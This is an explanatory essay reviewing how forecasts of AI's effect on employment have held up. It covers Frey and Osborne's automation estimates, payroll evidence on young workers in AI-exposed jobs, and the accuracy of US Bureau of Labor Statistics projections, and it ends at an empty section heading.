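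They thought AI could not come up with original ideas. It might write another Batman plot, they argued, but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They also argued that Marcel Duchamp could not have got the idea of submitting a porcelain urinal to a 1917 art exhibition by analysing impressionist paintings, and asked what prompt he would have given a machine. Their view had some experimental support, since AI's suggestions in a contest to solve a business problem were potentially valuable but generally less novel than people's. Their underlying argument was that AI does best when someone can define success in advance, as with the score in a video game, and that nobody can do this for something entirely new.

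They also suggested that language models were approaching their limits. The upper bound, they wrote, "may not be too far from current models". They gave several reasons:

- Developers had already used so much text that they could not increase the supply many times over, and AI-written text was starting to pollute the web.
- Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and it was unclear whether investors would pay for much larger models.
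- Many experts expected the steady improvement in computer chips to run out by about 2025.
- Human feedback was labour-intensive and seemed to have stopped helping.

Frey and Osborne concluded that generative AI would change jobs more than it removed them, and compared its effect to Uber's effect on taxi drivers. Satellite navigation had made it pointless for drivers to memorise a city's streets, so many more people could do the job when Uber arrived. In research that Frey had worked on, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber entered a city, but the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne expected the same for writers, designers and programmers. AI had helped beginners most in early experiments. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive on average, and novices gained more. Frey and Osborne therefore expected average writers to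 undercut better ones. They also didn't expect cheaper content to create much extra demand, because people have limited time to read and watch things.

Frey and Osborne did not update their 47 percent estimate. Frey told Meyer (2023) that generative AI "is not yet an automation technology" because it still needed a person to work with it. Frey and Osborne also expected resistance from office workers, who have more political influence than factory workers had when robots arrived. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike at the same time that year, partly over AI.

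### How the reappraisal has held up

The reappraisal's worst error was to suggest a ceiling. The best AI score on a test of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). By 2026 models were also solving open problems in mathematics.

Frey and Osborne qualified their forecast by writing that progress would slow "without further innovation". From 2024, developers made rapid gains by having models attempt huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems, then rewarding the answers that a computer could confirm were right. If this was the innovation they meant, Frey and Osborne predicted only that progress would slow if nobody in a field with thousands of well-funded researchers had a good idea. They came close to anticipating this method in a footnote, which said that AI's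 made-up claims could be fixed where there was a clear test of truth, but they thought such tests were rare.

Their argument about originality has held up better in art than in mathematics. AI's new proofs of long-standing problems are hard to dismiss as remixes, though mathematics suits machines because a proof is either valid or it isn't. Art has no such test, so critics would probably never agree on whether a machine had matched Duchamp.

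The forecasters were right that people would still be involved in the work. Software engineers now write less and less code themselves, according to Smith (2026) in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. They spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking the result and fitting it into a product. They still have a job, but it differs from the one that Frey and Osborne scored for risk of automation in 2013.

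### Young workers in exposed jobs

A profession can be highly exposed to AI and still be growing. The most detailed evidence on what has happened to exposed workers comes from the Stanford study that Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of *Race Against the Machine*, wrote with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five levels of exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task.

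They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

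Employers mostly did this by hiring less. People left exposed jobs less often than before, but each year some workers turned 26, and firms did not hire enough new people to replace them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some occupations people mostly hand whole tasks over to it, while in others they mostly work through tasks with it. An increase of one standard deviation in handing tasks over went with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for young workers. Working through tasks with Claude had no such relationship, and for workers in their forties it went with slightly faster growth. This is the best reason to think AI played a part, because a general slump in office hiring would have no obvious connection to how people use Claude. But the occupations differ in many other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not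 claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

These results fit badly with the comparison to Uber. Frey and Osborne expected beginners to gain and experienced workers to lose, mainly through lower pay. In the payroll data, beginners lost out, experienced workers did fine, and base pay hardly moved. But ADP's figures leave out bonuses and freelancers, and the comparison with Uber is most natural for freelance writing and design.

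### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Several economists have blamed interest rates instead of AI. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and more expensive borrowing can lead firms to hire fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Young workers' employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 points less after adjusting for interest rates.

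That adjustment is less decisive than it looks. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Their better argument is that the gap kept growing after rates started to fall.

The decline could also reflect the technology industry hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. But other exposed jobs had boomed too. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, was 13 points above its pre-pandemic level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. A correction for over-hiring could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which brought relative employment back to its pre-pandemic level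 by November 2022, but it does not explain the 17 points since then well.

The timing makes it hard to attribute all of the decline since ChatGPT's release to AI. In the simplest charts, the gap begins to open in early 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a firm cutting back generally. The decline then becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. AI is a more believable cause of a decline that starts in 2024, but this later start makes it doubtful that AI caused the early part of the 19 percent. The study of unemployment claims mentioned earlier also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

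Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because exposed jobs employ more graduates, and recent graduates had much of their schooling disrupted by the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In their other sample of firms it falls from 19 to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. They answer that AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. The data can't easily separate the two explanations, because none of the least exposed jobs employs many graduates.

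ADP's clients aren't typical employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, a gap that could have been chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the two figures were close, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differed mainly in education, health and public administration. So the finding is better supported for the kinds of firm that employ analysts and developers than for the economy as a whole.

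### Studies of unemployment

Researchers who look at unemployment instead of payrolls have mostly found less evidence of an effect from AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers whose occupations were most exposed to AI, but it had risen at least as fast among the least exposed. EIG (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier found that unemployment rose by 0.30 points among the most exposed workers by the beginning of 2025, and by more among the least exposed.

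These comparisons leave out people who have never had a job, such as new graduates, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, many of the people it affects won't be counted.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) avoided this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* by looking at all recent graduates. Their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had given up looking did not change the result.

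This is good evidence against a crisis in graduate employment, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study. Both studies could be right if young people are finding work, but less often the work they trained for. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP data, young people's total employment fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses.

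Another check used the government's monthly household survey to measure how often young people without a job moved into the most exposed occupations. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the starting rate at about 2.7 percent a month and finds almost no change compared with workers aged 30 to 49. But the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so hiring could have fallen by more than a quarter without the survey detecting it.

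In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reached the opposite conclusion from SIEPR. Unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. This agrees with the payroll study, which used different data. The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement with SIEPR, since the least exposed workers, many of them manual, have also struggled.

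California may be an exception to the pattern of firms hiring less rather than firing more. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, describes a state project that found more unemployment claims from highly exposed workers who were highly educated or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. The researchers warn that other changes in the economy could be responsible. Equitable Growth also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found no effect of language models on US employment or wages. Australia's employment department, DEWR, found no broad upheaval and reported that workers weren't changing occupations any faster than before.

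### Developers and translators

Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* puts programmers among the most exposed workers, based on how people actually use AI. Yet software developers' share of the American labour force was close to a record in August 2026 and rising steeply, according to a chart by the economist Guy Berger that Smith reproduces. This suggests that exposure does not lead directly to job losses. Smith thinks AI has created new work for developers, including building AI itself. Some of the jobs building AI depend on the current boom in AI investment, which is a reason for caution about the rise.

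Young developers have not shared in this growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "precipitous decline" in their employment and attribute it to several causes, including AI. Frey and Osborne's score of 0.042 was therefore a good guide to total employment up to 2026, but it was a poor guide to what software would be able to do and no help to a student deciding whether to study programming.

In *Messy Jobs*, discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that so much automation has eliminated so few jobs because most jobs are bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together. An experienced developer, for example, also has to find out what a customer wants and decide which of two faults to fix first. A beginner has fewer tasks, and more of them are self-contained ones that a manager can now give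 to a machine. This would explain the age gap, although firms will eventually need experienced developers who started as beginners.

This argument applies less to translators, because a client can often hand over a document and get a translation back without much discussion. AI could translate most kinds of text about as well as a fluent amateur by roughly the date researchers forecast in 2016. The effect on translators' livelihoods is hard to see in employment figures. Many are freelancers, so payroll records leave them out, and one who loses half her commissions still counts as employed. Job counts also don't show that some translators now correct machine translations for a lower fee, which is close to what Frey and Osborne expected when they compared AI to Uber.

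### Whether the order has reversed

Software can write a competent report or computer program, while no robot can do a cook's job in an ordinary restaurant. Frey and Osborne expected the opposite. This order of capabilities is the only part of the forecast that has clearly reversed, and job losses have not followed it. Clerical workers have lost the most jobs, as both Frey and Osborne and the labour economists predicted, while employment of lawyers, engineers and many kinds of managers has grown.

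Workers in their early twenties look like an exception, since their employment has fallen in jobs exposed to AI and grown in the rest, which include most manual work. But the exposed jobs include receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks as well as software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly separated these groups by the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. Young people's employment fell overall in occupations where more than 70 percent have one, and AI exposure made little difference to the size of the fall. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have one, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and the gap was visible for workers up to age 30.

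The comparison among graduate jobs is the weaker of the two because hardly any of those jobs have low exposure to AI. Even so, the evidence that AI is reducing work for young people is stronger for clerks than for professionals.

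## The US government's employment projections

Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made forecasts for the same occupations as Frey and Osborne over roughly the same years, but they assumed that technology would change work gradually. Their forecast of total employment growth across 27 occupations that writers on automation had named as threatened was almost exactly right. However, their forecasts for many of the individual occupations were far off, usually because they expected too little change.

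The Bureau of Labor Statistics started describing job prospects soon after the Second World War to give career information to veterans returning to civilian work. It now publishes ten-year projections every year. Frey and Osborne took their 2010 employment figures from the file that contains the bureau's projections for 2010 to 2020, but they ignored the projections, as Handel points out in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*.

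### How the bureau projects an occupation

The bureau begins with the size of the population and the labour force. It assumes full employment in the final year, so that it doesn't have to predict recessions. From there it estimates how much each industry will produce and how many people it will employ, then divides each industry's workers among occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for 832 occupations and 292 industries in its projections for 2024 to 2034. Leaving aside the self-employed, the number of jobs in an occupation is

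E = N₁ × s₁ + N₂ × s₂ + … + N₂₉₂ × s₂₉₂

Here N₁ is the number of workers the bureau expects in the first industry, and s₁ is the share of them who will be in that occupation.

The bureau accounts for new technology mostly by changing each occupation's share of an industry's jobs. Suppose insurers employ a million people and one in ten is a claims adjuster. If the bureau expects the industry to grow by 5 percent but cuts the adjusters' share by a tenth, from 10 to 9 percent, their number falls from 100,000 to 94,500. According to Handel, analysts typically change a share by about 10 percent for a large occupation or a mature trend, and by 20 to 30 percent for a small occupation or a newer trend. They make changes of around 50 percent only after careful consideration. These habits make it hard for the bureau to project that an occupation will collapse.

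The bureau also distinguishes between technologies that are technically feasible, those that a company has introduced and those that are spreading among employers. It does not change a projection on the basis of feasibility alone. Frey and Osborne's scores, by contrast, were about feasibility.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two examples of how the bureau accounts for new technology. In the early 2000s digital cameras were already replacing film, so the bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, even though the employment data didn't yet show a decline. The bureau was right about the direction but missed most of the decline, as the number fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s it correctly expected regulation and safety concerns to delay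 self-driving trucks, so it made no adjustment for them, and the number of truck drivers kept growing.

### Handel's 27 occupations

Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics also listed 27 occupations that four well-known works had used as examples of jobs at risk. The works were Frey and Osborne's study, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* and a 2017 McKinsey report. The occupations included truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers and translators, and together covered about a fifth of all US jobs. Handel was working for the bureau whose forecasts he was checking, but his figures are public.

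The bureau projected that employment in these 27 occupations would grow by 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5 percent. Both figures leave out public relations specialists, whom the bureau didn't count separately at the time.

The close match was partly luck. The bureau expected total US employment to grow by 10.1 percent, but the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis was unusually slow and employment grew by only 6.6 percent. The bureau had expected the threatened occupations to grow more slowly than the rest, but they grew slightly faster.

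Two large errors also mostly cancelled out. Handel put ten of the occupations, such as cleaners, truck drivers and translators, in a group that only the newest robots and AI were likely to threaten. These occupations gained about 690,000 more jobs than the bureau had projected. Older computers and the internet had already affected the others, such as telemarketers and ticket agents, which gained about 790,000 fewer jobs than projected.

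### How often occupations shrink quickly

Handel also calculated a base rate by counting how many of 669 occupations shrank by at least 25 percent per decade from 1999 to 2018. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades, which is close to the 47 percent that Handel treats as Frey and Osborne's forecast of job losses.

About 15 percent of the occupations shrank this fast, and they accounted for 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. Steep declines were less common in large occupations. The fast-shrinking occupations accounted for about 5 percent of jobs in occupations with more than 250,000 workers, compared with 13 percent in occupations with fewer than 50,000. Only 21 occupations, with 1 percent of all jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent.

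These figures include losses from foreign competition and offshoring, so machines caused only some of the declines. Many of the occupations that lost the most jobs, such as typists, data entry keyers and sewing machine operators, were shrinking because of technology or trade unrelated to recent AI. The period ended before employers had useful language models, so the base rate describes how fast occupations shrank under earlier technology.

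### The errors the total hides

The table shows some of the largest errors for individual occupations and two projections that were close. The first column comes from a survey that leaves out the self-employed, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
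| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Freight and stock labourers | +5% | −1% | +28% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −0.5% | +13% | +9% |
| Personal financial advisers | +87% | +30% | +30% |

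The bureau got the direction right for most of these occupations but badly underestimated the size of the change. Only some of its worst errors came from sudden changes in trend. Telemarketers, programmers, reporters and ticket agents had been losing jobs quickly for years, and the bureau expected the losses to slow sharply or stop. Repeating the previous decade's percentage change would have been more accurate for all four, though it would have given an absurd projection for translators. The trend for freight labourers did change suddenly, probably because online shopping created so much warehouse work.

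The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluated its 2008 to 2018 projections across all occupations and found that it had correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78 percent of the time. Always predicting growth would probably have done much worse, since only about 58 percent of the occupations in Handel's longer data grew. But the bureau was right only 52 percent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole. Its research on industries and technologies made its forecasts only slightly more accurate than a naive model based on each occupation's share of employment. Total error across detailed occupations was 14.7 percent for the bureau and 15.8 percent for the naive model.

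Other rounds had similar faults. Veneri (1997) found that the projections for 1995 got the direction of change right for all nine major occupational groups but were too conservative. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that the bureau had forecast broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the bureau had underestimated the overall change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists, for example, grew by 553 percent, against a projected 23 percent.

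### When jobs change their names

Some of these errors may come from changes in how statisticians classify jobs. "Data scientist" only recently became an official occupation, so part of its growth is probably people the bureau used to count under other occupations. The bureau also adopted a new classification in 2010, which made 81 of 840 occupations impossible to compare over the decade and may have slightly altered others.

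Programmers are the most important case. The bureau counted them separately from software engineers, although the two do much of the same work.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 427,000 | 414,000 | 250,000 |
| Software engineers, applications | 515,000 | 690,000 | 944,000 |
| Software engineers, systems | 395,000 | 515,000 | 421,000 |
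| All three | 1,336,000 | 1,619,000 | 1,616,000 |

Combined employment in the three occupations ended up within about 4,000 jobs of the projection. One would expect this if employers had started calling many of their programmers software engineers or developers. However, the bureau's researchers attribute the decline in programmers mostly to offshoring. Both explanations could be true, since firms may have sent routine coding abroad while hiring more people at home to design software. Either way, the 41 percent fall is poor evidence that the United States needed fewer people to write software.

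Handel left carpenters' helpers out of his list of the largest declines from 1999 to 2018 because he presumed that their recorded numbers fell due to changes in how the survey coded jobs. Such changes may also explain the more recent fall in the number of roofers' helpers. Handel also left out chief executives and executive secretaries, because the bureau had changed its coding to correct for inflated job titles.

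Reclassification is less likely to explain the errors about telemarketers and freight labourers, because call blocking and online shopping affected the amount of this work, whatever employers called it.

### Frey and Osborne's objection

Frey and Osborne argued that the bureau's projections lag behind technology. The projections start from historical staffing patterns, which don't yet show the effects of a technology in the early stages of development. In a passage that Handel quotes, they wrote that the projections assume technology will advance at its usual pace, and leave out breakthroughs that "may be seen as conjectural".

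They were right about the method, but its failures between 2008 and 2018 mostly had a different cause. The declines that the bureau underestimated came largely from call blocking, travel websites, offshoring and the loss of newspaper advertising to the internet, none of which was a conjectural breakthrough. Self-driving trucks were one, and the bureau was right to be cautious about them.

The earlier projections for 1978 to 1990 support the objection better. They did poorly, which Handel attributes to unusually rapid change in the mix of occupations. He thinks critics were wrong to conclude that the method always fails, since later rounds did better. But a method that fails when occupations are changing rapidly is least useful when people most want a forecast.

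By 2024, halfway through the period, several of the bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029 had already underestimated job losses, though Handel had seen no reason to think they would do so systematically. The number of customer service representatives had fallen by about 7 percent, compared with a projected 2 percent for the full decade. The number of cashiers had fallen by 12 percent, compared with a projected 7 percent. The bureau expected 20 percent more translators by 2029, but there were slightly fewer in 2024 than in 2019. It also underestimated growth in some jobs. The number of personal financial advisers rose by 24 percent in five years, compared with a projected 4 percent in ten. The pandemic distorted many of these figures, and AI can explain only part of the remaining differences.

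### AI in the projections for 2024 to 2034

For its 2024 to 2034 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, but not to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Its staff then considered whether AI would replace workers, make them more productive or increase demand for what they produce. Finally, they adjusted the projections "conservatively", according to the bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*.

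| Occupation | Projected change, 2024–34 | How the bureau expects AI to affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +15.8% | Writes and tests code, but increases demand for software |
| Medical secretaries | +4.2% | Speeds up billing, but demand for healthcare grows |
| Graphic designers | +2.1% | Produces first drafts more quickly |
| Interpreters and translators | +1.7% | Makes each translator more productive |
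| Paralegals | +0.2% | Reviews contracts and does research |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% | Turns speech into text |
| Claims adjusters | −5.1% | Estimates damage from photographs |
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | Answers simpler questions |
| All occupations | +3.1% | |

The bureau expects office and administrative jobs to shrink by 3.9 percent, the largest fall of any major group, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 10.1 percent. Older office software accounts for part of the expected clerical decline. The bureau assumes that technology will change employment as gradually as it has in the past, and it warns that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change". The table is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects will be gradual.

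The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2035, reduced expected growth in computer and mathematical jobs to 7.3 percent but hardly changed the projected fall in clerical jobs, now 4.0 percent. In the accompanying *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau acknowledges that technology may now advance faster than it did in the past.

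It also sorted occupations into four levels of AI exposure, using three studies of what AI could do and two of how people use it. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the top level, including web developers and customer service representatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high level is not a forecast of job losses. The ratings are somewhat out of date, because the first three studies covered AI's abilities only up to mid-2023.

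The projections look most likely to understate job losses in clerical work. By Levanon's measure, clerical employment was recently falling by more each year than the bureau expects in ten, although his figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The gap is smaller in the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, where employment in the occupations that the bureau considers exposed to AI, excluding medical secretaries, fell by 1.6 percent in the year to May 2025. At that rate, customer service jobs would fall to the bureau's projection for 2034 in less than four years.

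## Why the forecasts missed

Some forecasters expected too much automation, others expected too little, and Frey and Osborne made both errors, so enthusiasm for technology can't explain every miss.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Direction of the error | Timing of the error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Capability | Too little automation of driving, writing and diagnosis | No date given | Assumed that programmers must write out the rules |
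| Martin Ford, 2009 | Capability and employment | Radiologists kept their jobs | "Near future", but no sign of it 17 years later | Assumed a fixed amount of work |
| McKinsey, 2013 | Potential value | Too many robots | In 2025, a third of the lowest estimate | Assumed that adoption would go well |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Capability | Too little for professional work, too much for manual work | Professional work came first instead of last | Judged difficulty by what people find hard |
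| Pew respondents, 2014 | Employment | None, because they split evenly | Due in 2025 | Question too vague to score |
| Gartner, 2014 | Adoption and employment | Far too many jobs lost | Missed 2025 | Read capability as employment |
| Hinton, 2016 | Capability and employment | Software was slower than he expected, and jobs grew | Missed five years; ten was close for reading scans | Treated a job as one task |
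| AI researchers, 2016 | Capability | Too late for mathematics, code and essays; too early for laundry | 33 years for mathematics, 3 for code and essays | Judged difficulty by what people find hard |
| White House, 2016 | Jobs "threatened or substantially altered" | Not clear yet | No deadline | Outcome too vague to score |
| Car companies, 2016–19 | Capability and adoption | Driverless cars too early | Missed 2020 and 2021 | Underestimated rare situations |
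| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2008–18 | Employment | Too little change in single occupations | On its own date | Assumed gradual change |

Mistakes about what machines would be able to do mattered most, because they led forecasters to misjudge which jobs were most exposed to AI. Most of the false alarms about employment came from mistakes about how employers and customers would behave. Badly chosen experts, vague wording and careless headlines mattered less.

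### What is hard for a machine

Frey and Osborne ranked jobs using ratings of how demanding each job is for people, and took these as a guide to what a machine would need. Screwing in a light bulb, for example, counts as needing little dexterity, but it is easy for people only because almost every adult has excellent hands and eyes. A robot in an ordinary house would have to find the lamp, reach it without knocking anything over, and grip the glass without breaking it.

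Frey and Osborne illustrated their method by comparing a dishwasher's job with a public relations specialist's. They argued that the dishwasher's was easier to automate because it needs less social intelligence. Language models now draft press releases, but restaurants still employ people to wash dishes. Frey and Osborne also considered mathematicians fairly safe, because their job involves developing new principles. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 even expected machines to master surgery before research mathematics.

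Economists could make a similar mistake. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) listed developing a hypothesis and organising a closet among the tasks at which computers were often less sophisticated than preschool children. AI has since settled open problems in mathematics, but robots rarely tidy closets outside demonstrations. Autor grouped the two tasks together because people do both without being able to explain how. The difference in records turned out to matter more, because mathematicians write their work down and people leave almost no record of how they tidy.

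Levy and Murnane made a different mistake about driving, which they knew most adults find easy. They assumed that AI would keep following rules written out by programmers.

Frey and Osborne noticed that error but then made the same error about conversation. They discussed only one way to give a machine common sense, which was to scan a human brain and copy it in software, and they rightly thought this was unlikely within a decade or two.

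Autor came closer to identifying the problem when he wrote that a program trained on photographs may never learn what a chair is for. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but people can tell it would make a poor seat by thinking about the human body. He may have been right about photographs alone, but language models learned much of this from text.

Hinton, by contrast, correctly expected deep learning to be the method that would read scans, and it now reads many of them well. His forecast about radiologists still failed because he misjudged what their job involves.

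### From a task to a job

Hinton treated one task, reading scans, as nearly all of a radiologist's work. People with the same job title also do different work. Handel points out in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that software might replace accountants who mainly prepare tax returns without affecting other accountants. Employers can also change what a job involves. If software reviews a law firm's documents, the firm may give its staff other work instead of dismissing them.

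Machines have very rarely taken over an entire occupation. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Most still existed in some form, and he attributes only one disappearance, that of lift operators, largely to automation. Other occupations disappeared for different reasons, such as boarding-house keepers, who lost their customers, and telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete. This is good evidence against expecting whole occupations to vanish, but weaker evidence about how far they might shrink, because an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still exists.

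Treating a job as a single task caused little error in forecasts for jobs that consist almost entirely of one task. Proofreaders, for example, mostly check text for mistakes. Software has become good at this, and the number of proofreaders has fallen steeply.

Gartner's main mistake was to treat what software could do as a measure of how many people would lose work. An employer also has to find the software worth buying. Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin (2025), in *How many jobs will AI eliminate?*, cite a study by MIT economists, who found that computer vision, software that interprets images, could do at least one task in 36 percent of US private-sector jobs, but that using it would have made financial sense in only 8 percent. Gartner had expected machines to take a third of all jobs by 2025, but in a 2024 survey cited in the same paper, only 5 percent of American companies used AI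 to produce goods or services.

Frey and Osborne knew that cost affects automation. They noted that in the 18th century only Britain mechanised cotton production at first, because British wages were high compared with the price of machines. They still left wages out of their scores, arguing that automation becomes more profitable in the long run as wages rise. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help predict what happens in a particular decade.

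The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided this mistake, because it does not change a projection on feasibility alone.

### What customers do when the price falls

Most of the forecasters ignored demand. Frey and Osborne did so deliberately, though they acknowledged that technology also creates jobs when companies enter industries that have become more productive and hire people there.

Suppose software saves 30 percent of the labour needed to make something. Seven people can now do the work of ten, so each produces 1.43 times as much (1 divided by 0.7). If the price also falls by 30 percent, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

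Bessen derives the effect on employment from a simple model. If output per worker rises by a factor A and the price falls in proportion, sales rise by a factor of A to the power e. Each worker now produces A times as much, so dividing the growth in sales by A gives the change in employment:

new employment / old employment = A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If e is 0.5, the 30 percent price cut raises sales by 20 percent. Each item needs 30 percent less labour, so employment falls by 16 percent. If e is 1.5, sales rise by 71 percent and employment grows by 20 percent.

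| Elasticity of demand (e) | Change in jobs if software saves 30% of the labour | Change in jobs if software saves 90% of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −16% | −68% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +20% | +216% |

Martin Ford in effect assumed an elasticity of zero when he calculated that a fifth less work for radiologists meant a fifth fewer jobs. The table also shows why rapid progress in AI need not mean more job losses. If e is above 1, saving more labour creates more jobs.

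The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Competition forces companies to pass the whole saving on to customers.
- Wages stay the same, and so do customers' incomes.
- Labour is the only cost.
- The elasticity does not change as the price falls.
- People still do part of the work.

The assumption about costs can determine whether employment grows or falls. If wages are only half the cost of a product and the other costs stay the same, saving 30 percent of the labour cuts the price by 15 percent. With e at 1.5, sales then rise by 28 percent instead of 71 percent, and employment falls by 11 percent instead of growing by 20 percent.

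Elasticities also change over time. Bessen estimated them for three American industries, near the start of mass production and again in recent decades.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the 19th century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans bought 100 times as much cotton cloth. Together, these changes would have more than tripled the labour the mills needed. Later, rising output per worker destroyed jobs. The number of production workers in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and employment in steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s.

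Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth was expensive, many people could afford only a few clothes, so sales rose a lot when the price fell. Once people had plenty of clothes and curtains, further price cuts hardly made them buy more.

His estimated curves match the historical figures very closely, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because he partly assumed the pattern. On the type of demand curve he chose, the elasticity always falls from above 1 to below 1 if the price drops far enough. The rise and fall in employment is still not in doubt, because it appears in the counts of workers.

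All three are manufacturing industries, and nobody knows whether services will follow the same path. Candelon and colleagues ask what would happen if AI cut the price of legal services to a tenth of its current level. On Bessen's formula, the number of people doing legal work would fall by about two-thirds if e were 0.5 and more than triple if e were 1.5. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in a law firm could not tell whether the number of lawyers would rise or fall without also knowing e.

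Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, as when an ageing population needs more care aides. But growing demand cannot preserve a job once machines do all of it. People may take more rides if driverless taxis make them cheaper, but this would create no work for taxi drivers. Bessen excludes such cases from his model, and in 2018 he wrote that AI might soon completely automate the jobs of drivers and warehouse workers.

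### Experts, dates and headlines

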